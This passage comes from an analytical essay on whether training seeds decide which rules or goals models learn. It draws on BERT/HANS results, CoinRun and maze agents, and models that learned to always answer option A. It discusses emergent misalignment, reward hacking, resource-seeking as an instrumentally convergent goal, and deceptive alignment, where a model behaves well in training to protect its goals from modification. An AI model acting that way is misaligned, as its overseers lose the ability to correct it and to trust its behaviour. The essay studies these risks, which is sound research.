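Schreiber and Goldstein found clearer signs of seed dependence when they tested during training whether the models repeated common falsehoods. With seed 100, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned the whole coding task before its truthfulness declined, but with seed 200 it had learned only about 6%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 93% under one seed and none under the other. So even at 70 and 671 billion parameters, the fine-tuning seed could change the order in which a model learned the narrow coding task and became less truthful in general. Two seeds are too few to say how often this happens.

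In smaller models, the fine-tuning seed seems to affect how severe such damage is more than whether it occurs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made models more harmful regardless of the seed. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

### The search for better-behaved minima

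The BERT result depends on runs that fit their training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such runs in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on risky financial advice. They varied the learning schedule rather than the seed, hoping to steer some runs to a different minimum. The schedule sets how large the updates are at each stage of training.

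They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and a better alignment score (from 0 to 100), and recorded the largest difference in score. A large difference would indicate an alternative minimum with less misalignment. The largest difference was 16 to 17 points on the 24 questions from earlier work, but only 1.5 to 4.1 points on sets of 200 and 320 questions. Most of the apparent variation between runs therefore came from the small number of test questions, much as Jordan found for image classifiers. Runs with lower training loss were generally more misaligned.

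Zhang and colleagues conclude that the runs may all have reached one minimum, or several minima that all produce broad misalignment. Either way, the runs seem to share this failure in this setting. A different seed might still have led to a different outcome, though changing the schedule is at least as drastic as changing the order of examples.

They studied variation between questions in the most detail. The same fine-tuned model can be harmless on some questions and much more harmful on others. The network's internal response to a question *before* the harmful fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of this variation, so what the model had learned earlier partly determined where the misalignment would appear. This fits the evidence that pretraining matters, but it comes from single pretrained models and so doesn't show the effect of changing the pretraining seed.

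Small changes in the data may matter more than the schedule. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found emergent misalignment highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. In one case, a few well-behaved examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but the model could again become misaligned after the researchers evened out a superficial difference in the data. If surface features can matter this much, a single run is a poor basis for claims about what models learn from a data set. Yet *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight models on 13 data sets, used only one fine-tuning seed for each of the 104 combinations because more would have taken too much computing time. Its error estimates therefore leave out the variation between runs.

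### Why fine-tuning seeds were enough for BERT

When only the fine-tuning seed varied, the BERT copies' scores on examples with swapped subjects and objects had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. The corresponding standard deviation in Yang and Park's random sample was about 2 points.

BERT's pretraining may have produced the suspected near tie between rules on these sentences. If so, the hundred copies would resemble a boundary model, whose outcome can depend on the order of the examples. Yang and Park don't apply their finding to BERT, and nobody has tested this explanation.

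Scores near zero can't vary much, which explains part of the pattern. But neither the good model in their grid nor the boundary models scored close to zero. The limit therefore can't explain why the good model's scores ranged over 0.04 around a median of 0.34, while two of the boundary models ranged over about 0.17 around a median of 0.23.

Someone could test the hypothesis by pretraining BERT several times and fine-tuning each result on MNLI many times, as D'Amour and colleagues did with BERT-large. If the hypothesis is right, the fine-tuned copies from some pretraining runs should nearly all fail on swapped sentences, or nearly all succeed, while copies from other runs should vary widely. If every pretraining run gave the same wide spread, the cause would have to be MNLI or BERT's design rather than chance in one pretraining run.

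A second explanation is the fine-tuning procedure. The BERT copies formed clear clusters only when fine-tuning began with an untrained, random classifier. Newer language models usually answer in words, using their existing output layer, so fine-tuning them involves less of this randomness. Most of the studies of large models, however, used methods that train a small set of added weights, which reintroduces some of it.

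A third possibility is that BERT's pretraining was too short. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* suggests that after long pretraining, one set of features stands out as the most useful for a new task, so every fine-tuning run adopts it. On this view, models trained on a lot of data for their size, such as LLaMA, should give more consistent results than GPT-3. The evidence is mixed, since RoBERTa, which was pretrained for longer, showed no clear clusters but still had unsteady HANS scores.

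These explanations are compatible. For instance, longer pretraining could make near ties rarer by favoring one rule more clearly. That rule might still be the wrong one, and pretraining with another seed might have favored a different rule.

### Reinforcement learning and frontier models

The fine-tuning in these experiments taught models from examples, whereas developers also train their most capable models with reinforcement learning. None of the studies above repeats reinforcement learning on a language model with different seeds. The closest evidence concerns reward models, which rate texts as a human judge would and provide the reward for this training. *Speculative inferences* reports that, in a well-known experiment on summarizing text, training three to ten reward models with different seeds and keeping the best improved performance. Two reward models that differ by chance could reward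 different behavior, but the experiment did not test whether this would lead the final language models to follow different rules.

None of these works reports that a developer has retrained a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, many times to compare the results. The largest models pretrained repeatedly had a billion parameters, and the largest fine-tuned repeatedly had 671 billion but used only two seeds. Premise 4 is therefore an extrapolation for frontier models, and cost is the main obstacle to testing it. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* notes that even fine-tuning, which costs far less than pretraining, is rarely compared across several seeds for large models.

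## From learned rules to learned goals

Premise 5 is that learned goals relate to reward the way learned rules relate to labels. Whether this is true depends partly on what counts as a goal, and alignment researchers define goal misgeneralization in several ways. The narrowest definition applies only to agents that act as if they are pursuing a goal. A broader one also covers classifiers, so some of BERT's errors could count as goal misgeneralization without any analogy between rules and goals.

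### A test for goal-directed behavior

Langosco and colleagues consider an agent trained to maximize a reward, *R*, which they call the intended objective. They say the agent misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new environment, it still acts capably but earns little of *R* because it appears to optimize a different reward, *R*′, which they call its behavioral objective.

"Appears to optimize" needs a test, because an observer can describe almost any behavior as the pursuit of something, even getting stuck in a corner. The test compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of where the system went and what it did:

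$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first sum covers the case where the trajectory comes from an agent pursuing some reward *R*. The second covers the case where it comes from a device *d*, which responds to observations in a fixed way without pursuing a goal. The factor η is the plausibility of each reward or device before seeing the trajectory. Goal misgeneralization requires that the reward be low in the new environment and that *p*<sub>agt</sub> exceed *p*<sub>dev</sub> on average.

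Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. For a path that led straight to where the goal used to be, the negative log probability was 14.1 for an agent and 30 for a device. Lower values mean a better explanation, so the formula correctly classified the path as goal-directed. For a path that wandered randomly until it met a memorized route, the values were 72 and 69, and the formula gave an agent a probability of only 7%. But a script, not a trained network, generated these paths, and the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

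*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a more practical check. It scores trained agents on both the intended reward and the proxy goal's reward, on levels where the two goals require different behavior. An agent that earns little intended reward but plenty of proxy reward is still capable, but is using its abilities for something other than the intended goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

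The coin experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The agent earns 10 points for getting the coin and none for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin beside the wall at the right end, then moved the coin to random places.

Running past the moved coin to the end of the level fits at least two proxy goals, "move right" and "reach the wall". To tell them apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 trials and kept moving through it every time, which supports "move right". But the network's critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. So the critic and the component that chooses the moves had learned different proxies in the same training run.

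Goal generalization improved greatly when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, even though an agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most 2% of the available reward. Enlarging MNLI by 8% with HANS-like pairs had a similarly large effect on BERT. But a small change to the training data isn't always enough. In a maze game where the goal was cheese in the upper right corner, agents kept using the corner as a guide even when the cheese could be anywhere in a region around it, until that region was quite large.

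Shah and colleagues replicated the coin result with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent earned almost the same reward in the test levels when the coin was invisible, so it seems to have collected coins only by accident. When the training levels had coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level, agents learned to find coins throughout the level. These results are averages over ten seeds, so they show that the failure was common but not how much individual runs differed. In another experiment, they discarded the best and worst of ten seeds before evaluating the rest. This is a reasonable way to get a stable average, but it removes the outliers that would be of interest in a study of seeds.

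### A definition that includes classifiers

Shah and colleagues also offer a definition that applies to any learning system. It has two parts:

1. **Capability.** A model is capable of a task in some setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, for instance with a better prompt or a little fine-tuning.
2. **Consistency with a goal.** A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well, without any tuning.

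Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting can do the intended task, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The model doesn't need to represent a goal internally or want to pursue it.

Their language-model example involves no reward and no change to the weights. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, with ten example conversations. In each, the user asks for the value of an expression with two unknowns, such as *j* + *o* − 6, and the computer asks for *j* and *o* before answering. Given expressions with one or three unknowns, Gopher asked for the values it needed. But given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user replied.

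The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all variables were known, so the redundant question was clearly a mistake. Gopher could still do the sum. Its behavior and all ten examples fit the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

Shah and colleagues also count some image classifiers as cases. One was trained to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which all the wolves stood in snow, and it then labeled any animal in snow a wolf. In their terms, its goal was to detect snow.

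By the same reasoning, BERT's behavior on the passives in HANS looks like goal misgeneralization. Nearly every copy of BERT behaved as if its task was to report whether the hypothesis reused the premise's words. It is less certain that BERT was capable of the intended task, because the training that taught it to handle such sentences included 30,000 additional pairs, which may be too many to count as quick tuning.

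The definition fits best where all runs failed in the same way, and worst on the pairs with swapped subjects and objects, where the seed made the most difference. A copy that scored 0% on these pairs was consistently doing a different task, but one that scored 50% was doing neither task well.

### When training cannot tell two goals apart

Neither definition explains when a wrong goal can survive training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives one sufficient condition, called goal-environment ambiguity. Let *U* be the training objective, *Ũ* another objective, and 𝒮 the set of training distributions, which are the different conditions under which training takes place. A policy π is a complete way of acting. Training is ambiguous between the two objectives if

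$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\,U\,] \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\,\tilde{U}\,] \qquad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}$$

This means that under every training condition, exactly the same policies are best for both objectives. In CoinRun, *U* could be reaching the coin and *Ũ* reaching the place beside the end wall where the coin always lies during training.

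Ambiguity does no harm if the two objectives also agree everywhere else. The paper therefore adds a condition called substantial divergence, which means that on some distribution, possibly outside training, every policy that is best for *Ũ* does very badly on *U*. Moving the coin creates such a distribution.

Although the definition refers to policies and utilities, it also covers classifiers. One of the paper's examples is a model trained on a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. If every label in training is right, "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" have the same optimal policies. Those policies differ on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice. The library's two rules are related in the same way when every request in the data ends in a question mark and no other message does.

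Exact ambiguity is rare in practice, and goals can misgeneralize without it. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was almost always useful. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Collecting keys and opening chests had never been exactly equivalent goals, since only opening chests earned reward. A more realistic condition would allow the goals to differ slightly in reward, as the margin ε does in the definition of underspecification.

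The condition also concerns only the best policies, so two objectives that share those can still rank weaker policies differently. A proxy that rewards each step to the right would give an untrained agent reward long before it reached its first coin, and Langosco and colleagues expect such proxies to be easier to learn. Ambiguity in the formal sense therefore does not mean that both goals are equally likely to be learned.

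### What corresponds to what

The definitions make it possible to check the analogy between classifiers and agents part by part.

| Text classifier | Agent trained by reward | Does the match follow from the definitions? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Reward | Yes, as sources of a score |
| Heuristic | Proxy goal | Only under the broader definition |
| Diagnostic set | New environment | Yes, if the two candidates behave differently there |
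| Equal test score | Equal training reward | In part |

Shah and colleagues describe all training as choosing a function by its score on the training data. Labels and reward play the same role in this description, since a classifier's score comes from the labels and an agent's from the reward. They are alike only in this role, because a label gives the correct answer, while a reward just rates what the agent happened to do.

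A heuristic counts as a proxy goal if the behavior only has to fit some other task well. If the behavior must also look more like an agent's than a device's, calling the heuristic a proxy goal is an assumption. Labeling a sentence pair takes a single step, so it involves no route or obstacle that could help distinguish a system pursuing a goal from one that merely reacts.

A diagnostic set and a new environment can both distinguish between candidates that agreed in training, but only if they contain cases where those candidates give different results. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls its test levels "distinguishing levels". A new environment with unfamiliar scenery would not show which goal was learned if the coin were still at the end.

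The last row holds in only one direction. If training is ambiguous between two goals, perfect agents for each will earn equal reward, but two agents with equal reward may have the same goal, and they may succeed on different levels. Test scores have the same limitation, so equal MNLI scores were evidence about the models' rules only when combined with HANS results.

None of the definitions implies that the seed determines the goal. Shah and colleagues write that the function that training returns depends on inductive biases and on random effects such as the initial weights, but they don't estimate how much each contributes. Estimating this requires repeated training.

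### Maze agents that changed with the seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek did this with more than 1,000 agents and 10 million test episodes. They began with another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked its way, so it seemed to have learned the color rather than the shape.

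This result was weaker than it looked because the agents received a much reduced image of the maze, in which the line disappeared completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version with a small maze, no dead ends and objects in pure colors. Training one agent took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could repeat the training hundreds of times.

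They measured competence by the number of steps an agent needed to reach either object. A trained agent took about 4 steps, and an agent moving at random took about 96. They measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other. Because agents stepped on even an invisible object about 20% of the time on their way to the line, a score of 80% counted as a full preference.

Of the first 100 agents, most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, and a few had no preference. When the same agents chose between the yellow gem and a green line, many competent ones went for the line while others still went for the gem. A tester who used only red lines would have wrongly concluded that the agents broadly agreed about color.

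The proposed explanation is that computers store each image as a red, a green and a blue channel, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both. The table shows what two imaginary agents would do against a black background if each relied on only one channel.

| Choice | Agent using the red channel | Agent using the green channel |
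|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Both visible; goes for the line | Only the gem visible; goes for the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Only the gem visible; goes for the gem | Both visible; goes for the line |

Each agent seems to pursue shape in one test and color in the other, but it follows the same rule throughout. Neither "find yellow things" nor "find lines" describes that rule. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the choice of channel arbitrary, and it was arbitrary in both senses given in premise 3.

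In the original mazes, background textures were unevenly spread over the channels, which may be why the red and green lines gave different results. With 100 new agents and black backgrounds, the results for the two colors were much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Their choices explained 56% of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line. This supports the channel explanation well but leaves almost half the variation unexplained.

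Another result is harder to reconcile with it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to find a red line on black, which is visible in only one channel. Because the agents had no choice of channel, the researchers expected them to behave alike. Instead, roughly half went for a yellow line and half for a red gem, and the researchers say they can't explain why.

To look for rare behavior, they trained 512 agents to find a white line, which appears in all three color channels, and gave each agent 11 choices. One competent agent of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. They tested each choice in 1,000 mazes, so luck in the test mazes is unlikely to explain this preference. But a single case gives only a rough idea of how common such agents are, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Some of the other outliers had lost their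 competence in certain tests, so they don't count as goal misgeneralization.

The study is the closest counterpart to the hundred copies of BERT, except that each seed also changed the training mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that the environment may be too simple for agents to learn any meaningful generalization. They expect agents with more complex vision to have real preferences for color or shape, even if these agents did not.

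Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide some evidence that maze agents can have real preferences. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors, some with one goal and some with two goals in succession. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairings of 24 objects. They scored each object using three quarters of an agent's choices, and the scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairings. Training had not required the agents to be this consistent.

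In these mazes, shape tended to matter more than color, the reverse of the original result. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, and swapping the order of two goals that shared a feature could change an agent's final preferences considerably. So training history can systematically affect a learned goal, apart from any effect of the seed. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so we can't tell from their results how large the seed's effect is.

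### Language models that learned to choose option A

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) makes the comparison in language models again, this time with reinforcement learning and three seeds. The researchers turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. They rewarded the models for choosing the correct option and for using the right format. Solving the problem and choosing A therefore earned the same reward, so this is a nearly pure case of goal-environment ambiguity. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions with the options shuffled.

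They then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options. After ordinary training, Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) got about 67% right. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A about 99% of the time and got 26% right. Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, even though they had received the same kind of reward. The outcome here depended heavily on the model, which suggests that what a model can already do before fine-tuning affects which solution it learns.

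Some of the affected models could still do the mathematics. In one case, the model correctly worked out that one juice box costs $2 more than another, which was option D, and then chose A. In the runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model's written reasoning reached the correct number but the model chose a wrong option on about 29% of questions. This matches Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires a retained capability together with behavior that fits another goal. Under Langosco and colleagues' test, such a model might instead count as a device, since always answering "A" is such a simple rule.

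The rule is clearest in a question about which of two careers to choose, killing people for money or honest work. With killing as option A, the affected Qwen2.5-1.5B model chose it in 84% of 50 samples. After the researchers swapped the options, it never chose killing. Like a HANS pair, the swap separates two explanations, and it shows that the model was following the option's position and had not come to favor killing.

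Mishra and colleagues report that the timing and strength of the shift towards A differed across models and seeds. Some models varied more between seeds than others. On 50 exam questions from other subjects, the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs all chose A between about 72% and 80% of the time, so that model failed with every seed. Llama 3.1-8B varied more: the share of questions on which it reasoned correctly but chose wrongly averaged 16%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points between seeds. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points if the answers to the 135 questions were independent. These estimates are rough because there were only three seeds.

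Seeds also affected how well the runs unlearned the shortcut. The Qwen2.5-1.5B runs had learned nearly the same shortcut, and the researchers tried to remove it with 200 more training steps on shuffled options. Afterward, the share of correctly reasoned but wrong choices averaged 18%, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

### The analogy that the definitions support

Classifiers and agents share a selection problem. Training gives several candidates the same or nearly the same score, and something other than the score determines which one results. This much follows from the definitions, whether training uses labels or rewards.

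The definitions don't support treating a heuristic as the same kind of thing as a goal, or expecting seeds to cause as much variation in agents as in BERT. The coin agents all failed in the same way, while the maze agents differed from one another. Among the language models that learned to choose A, the seed mattered more for some than for others.

Premise 5 is therefore safer if it claims only that reward, like labels, can be consistent with several solutions, some of which may amount to pursuing different goals. The argument's conclusion then still holds if "arbitrary" means unrelated to the designer's intention. If "arbitrary" means dependent on the seed, the main evidence from agents comes from a small maze, where the learned "goal" may be little more than a response to a color channel.

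## Where the analogy with goals breaks down

A critic can accept the part of premise 5 that says several solutions can fit the same reward, just as they can fit the same labels, and still deny that the hundred copies of BERT are evidence about the goals of agents. There are at least six grounds for denying it. Researchers have openly debated one, that AI systems fail too inconsistently to be pursuing any goal. The other five apply distinctions and data from published work to an argument that the researchers who did that work did not discuss.

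### Competence

Goal misgeneralization is alarming because the system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. Ngo and colleagues contrast it with capability misgeneralization, in which the system acts incompetently. A copy of BERT that infers "The lawyer visited the doctor" from "The doctor visited the lawyer" may just be bad at reading sentences, which does not imply that it has a wrong goal.

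Ngo and colleagues use an agent with two learned parts to explain why the difference matters. A world model predicts what each action will lead to, a reward model predicts how much reward the result will bring, and the agent picks the plan with the highest predicted reward. If the world model is poor, improving it makes the agent fail less. But if the reward model wrongly predicts more reward for reaching the end of the level than for getting the coin, a better world model only makes the agent reach the end of the level more reliably. This suggests testing whether BERT's errors become rarer or more common as its handling of grammar improves.

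The test only makes sense if low scores reflect a rule, and on HANS they mostly do. On 1,000 pairs with swapped subjects and objects, the average score of 19% is about 20 standard deviations below chance. But a program that always printed "entailment" would score 0% on the same pairs without being competent. The copies must be doing more than that, since such a program would get only about a third of MNLI right. Still, HANS alone can't show that they apply the overlap heuristic to its stilted sentences, because every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise. A control could pair "The doctor visited the lawyer" with "The doctor visited the artist". A copy that relies on overlap should usually stop answering "entailment", while one that accepts any short sentence about people such as doctors and lawyers would keep giving that answer.

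Errors that change together across runs don't prove that a model follows a named rule either. Zhou and colleagues print the two HANS items whose results were most closely linked in their runs of BERT. One is the true inference from "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited" to "The author encouraged the lawyer". The other is the false inference from "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager" to "The senators supported the manager". Their covariance of 0.278 is the highest that ten runs allow, which would mean that five runs got both items right and five got both wrong. The constituent heuristic can't explain why five runs got both wrong, because it gives the right answer to the first item. Since HANS contains about 450 million possible pairings of items, a perfect match between two of them could easily be luck.

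The grammar test gives different results for different heuristics. RoBERTa, which had ten times as much pretraining data as BERT, did much better on false lexical overlap, so those errors look like a lack of capability. By contrast, a model has to find the clauses in a sentence before it can apply the constituent heuristic. Juneja and colleagues found that the copies of BERT that resisted this heuristic tended to ignore word order. The copies with better grammar tended to apply the wrong rule more consistently, much as a better world model helps an agent pursue a wrong goal.

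The objection therefore holds for the copies with middling scores on swapped subjects and objects, but not for those with scores near 0%. The middling scores look more like the result of uncertainty than of a different rule.

### Choosing means to an end

A goal guides the choice of means across situations. Someone who wants coffee, for example, will go to the kitchen, or to a café if the machine is broken. A heuristic like BERT's only maps an input to a label, so it involves no choice of means. How much this difference matters depends on what counts as having a goal.

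Behavioral accounts are based only on what a system does. Shah and colleagues ask whether its behavior fits some other goal, and Langosco and colleagues ask whether its behavior is better explained as that of an agent or a device. Langosco and colleagues admit that this division is somewhat restrictive and does not naturally fit systems made up of several agents. Representational accounts also cover how the behavior comes about. For Ngo and colleagues, a system plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses its behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to outcomes it favors.

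These accounts can lead to different conclusions about the coin agent. Suppose its network has only two reflexes, pressing right and jumping when an obstacle is near. On a behavioral account, it may well have the goal of moving right, because it does so competently in many different levels. On the representational account, it has no goal, because it predicts nothing. Another agent might plan a route to the end of the level and behave identically in all those levels. The two would behave differently in a level where the only way forward starts with a detour to the left. The planner would take the detour, while the reflex agent would keep running into the wall. A wrong goal is dangerous in large part because an agent can find new ways to pursue it when the old ones fail.

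A classifier gives one label and stops, so it can't take such a detour. What the copies of BERT learned didn't even carry over between constructions. The copy that did best on swapped active sentences still failed on passives. By contrast, InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed instructions in French, as Ngo and colleagues mention.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* showed with a stitching experiment that the copies did differ internally, but that result doesn't suggest that either group predicted outcomes and preferred some of them.

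A defender of the analogy can point out that some planners contain a part very like a classifier. Ngo and colleagues describe PlaNet, an agent that learns to estimate the current state of its environment, to predict how actions change that state, and to predict the reward in each state. To choose what to do, it generates many sequences of actions and estimates the total reward of each:

$$\hat R(a_t,\dots,a_{t+H}) = \sum_{k=t+1}^{t+H+1} \hat r(s_k), \qquad s_{k+1} \sim p(s_{k+1}\mid s_k, a_k)$$

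Here *a* is an action, *s* is a predicted state, *H* is how far ahead the agent plans, and *r̂* is the predicted reward. The agent learns *r̂* from examples of states and their rewards, much as a classifier learns from texts and their labels. If the coin is always beside the end wall in those examples, *r̂* can depend on either one. The agent will then plan to reach whichever one *r̂* depends on, so a heuristic in *r̂* would in effect be the agent's goal.

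The objection defeats any claim that the copies of BERT had goals, but it leaves open the narrower claim that a component trained like a classifier could determine a planner's goal. This narrower claim applies most directly to agents with a separate reward model. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much networks without one plan towards internal goals, though they expect such planning to become much more common.

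### Convergence among capable agents

Strong players of a game often discover the same strategies. According to Ngo and colleagues, AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, acquired a range of human chess concepts, including "king safety", which programmers had written by hand into the chess engine Stockfish. McCoy and colleagues note that people likewise tend to arrive at similar linguistic rules despite hearing very different sentences as children. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models' representations and errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If this continues, the seed might matter less in more capable models.

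But in chess every player has the same aim, so the agreement concerns means. Agents with different aims can also agree on means. Ngo and colleagues draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some subgoals, such as acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. They also cite a formal version by Turner and colleagues, who define the power of a state as its average value over many reward functions:

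$$\text{power}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\,[\,V_R(s)\,]$$

*V<sub>R</sub>*(*s*) is how well an agent pursuing the reward function *R* can do from state *s*, and a state's power is the average of this value over reward functions. Suppose agents must choose between two doors, with three rooms behind the left door and one behind the right, and each agent's reward for each room is a random number between 0 and 1. The left door has a power of 0.75, because an agent that goes left can pick the best of three rooms, while the right door has a power of 0.50. Although the agents want different rooms, most go left, because an agent's favorite room is behind the left door three times out of four.

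This kind of convergence is no evidence that final goals agree, because the result is an average over agents whose goals differ. It can even hide the differences, since someone who watched agents from a hundred runs choose the left door might conclude that they all had the same goal.

Final goals could also converge across runs, though perhaps on a wrong one. Ngo and colleagues expect training to favor goals that correlate consistently with reward. Training on a wider range of tasks would break many accidental correlations, such as the one between the coin and the wall, but not those that most tasks share. Many real tasks require resources, so every run might reinforce the goal of acquiring them. That goal would be arbitrary in the sense of being unrelated to what the designer wanted, but it would not vary with the seed.

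Greater capability might also make goals *less* alike. Ngo and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, in which a system that understands its own training behaves well because high reward protects its goals from modification and makes people more likely to deploy it. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this behavior, so reward would no longer distinguish between such goals, and a great many candidates could be nearly tied instead of two. This argument is theoretical. In the main experiment that Ngo and colleagues cite for it, such behavior often persisted through safety training, but the researchers had first trained the models to behave that way.

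If different training runs converged on the same goals, and not only on the same means, that would be a serious objection to the claim that goals vary by chance. The chess evidence doesn't show this. Even if runs did converge on a goal, it might have nothing to do with what the designer intended.

### Concepts from pretraining

A large language model is pretrained on so much text that it may already represent what its designers want. In the library example, the model would have learned what a request is from millions of letters and emails, so fine-tuning on a few thousand labeled messages would only have to select an existing rule, not build one. InstructGPT's success with French instructions is consistent with this. Ngo and colleagues take it to suggest that the model had learned a representation of obedience that applied across languages.

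If the intended concept is much easier to use than any heuristic, every run should adopt it and the seed should hardly matter. In the experiment where the correct answer was always option A, most of the larger models kept solving the problems, which gives this some support.

But models learn wrong concepts in pretraining along with the right one. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the goals of the people whose writing they imitate, and those people include liars and flatterers as well as honest advisers. A large model may therefore start fine-tuning with more candidate goals than a small one. A model may also have the right concept and not use it. BERT could match subjects with their verbs after pretraining, yet its fine-tuned copies often didn't use the difference between subject and object.

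Ngo and colleagues argue that the training algorithm selects a model's goals, and the model doesn't. This is their reply to some people's hope that a very capable model would understand what its developers really wanted and adopt that as its goal. They mention a finding that when the examples in a prompt had consistently false labels, smaller models commonly ignored the labels, while larger ones detected the pattern and produced more false answers. The larger models were presumably better at identifying the true answers, but they were also better at following the false labels.

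If fine-tuning selects among concepts the model already has, its choice may depend on how clearly the model represents each one. That clarity may depend on the pretraining seed, which mattered more than the fine-tuning seed in Yang and Park's experiments. The choice would then be just as arbitrary, but largely settled before fine-tuning began.

This objection weakens the idea that the *fine-tuning* seed determines the goals of large models more than the other five do. Whether it also makes the outcome less arbitrary depends on how often the intended concept is the easiest to learn, and the option A experiment shows this for only one task.

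### A test set built to find heuristics

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS to expose three heuristics they already suspected models of using. Even so, scores varied dramatically between seeds in only one of its six categories. Disagreement between seeds on such a targeted test doesn't show how common it is elsewhere.

Pairs that break the overlap heuristic could be very rare in use. If they were as rare as in the MNLI training set, two copies of the model whose accuracy differed by 66 points across all such pairs would differ by about 0.04 percentage points in overall accuracy.

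The results of Zhou and colleagues seem to support the objection, because scores were steadier on sentences from natural sources. Their comparison includes EQUATE, a collection of inference problems about quantities, which they split into natural and synthetic parts. The table covers ten runs of the smaller BERT. Its last column gives the average share of items that one of two runs gets right and the other gets wrong, calculated from the independent part of the variance and the size of each set.

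| Test set | How the sentences arose | Standard deviation of scores (points) | The same if items varied independently | Items on which two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Mostly real texts, with hypotheses by online workers | 0.24 | 0.18 | 6% |
| HANS | Templates | 1.51 | 0.10 | 6% |
| EQUATE, natural part | Real-world sources | 0.66 | 0.59 | 10% |
| EQUATE, synthetic part | Controlled synthetic tests | 3.47 | 0.31 | 16% |

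Scores on the synthetic part of EQUATE varied about five times as much as scores on the natural part, but the share of items on which two runs differed was less than twice as large. Runs with different seeds differed on about the same share of items in HANS as in MNLI, which contains more ordinary material. On HANS the affected answers tended to change together, whereas on natural text most of the changes canceled out, so the average score can stay steady even when runs differ on many items.

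The spread on HANS also isn't just the result of stopping training at an unlucky moment. Zhou and colleagues used 80% of HANS to choose the best snapshot of each run, then tested that snapshot on the other 20%. Choosing snapshots this way instead of by MNLI score raised the average from 61.6% to 64.3%, but lowered the standard deviation only from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

HANS shows that such differences exist, but the objection is right that it doesn't estimate how often they matter. The same is true of the coin experiment, where the researchers moved the coin to separate two goals that had coincided. But rarity is less reassuring for an agent than for a classifier. A difference of 0.04 points is negligible in a text classifier, while an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in one situation out of 2,000 could do lasting damage in that situation.

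### Inconsistent errors

If AI systems fail mostly at random, it may not matter much which wrong goal a seed would favor. Hägele and colleagues investigated whether models fail by consistently pursuing something unintended or by being a "hot mess", taking actions that further no goal at all. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into bias, the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, the part that changes. For multiple-choice questions they used

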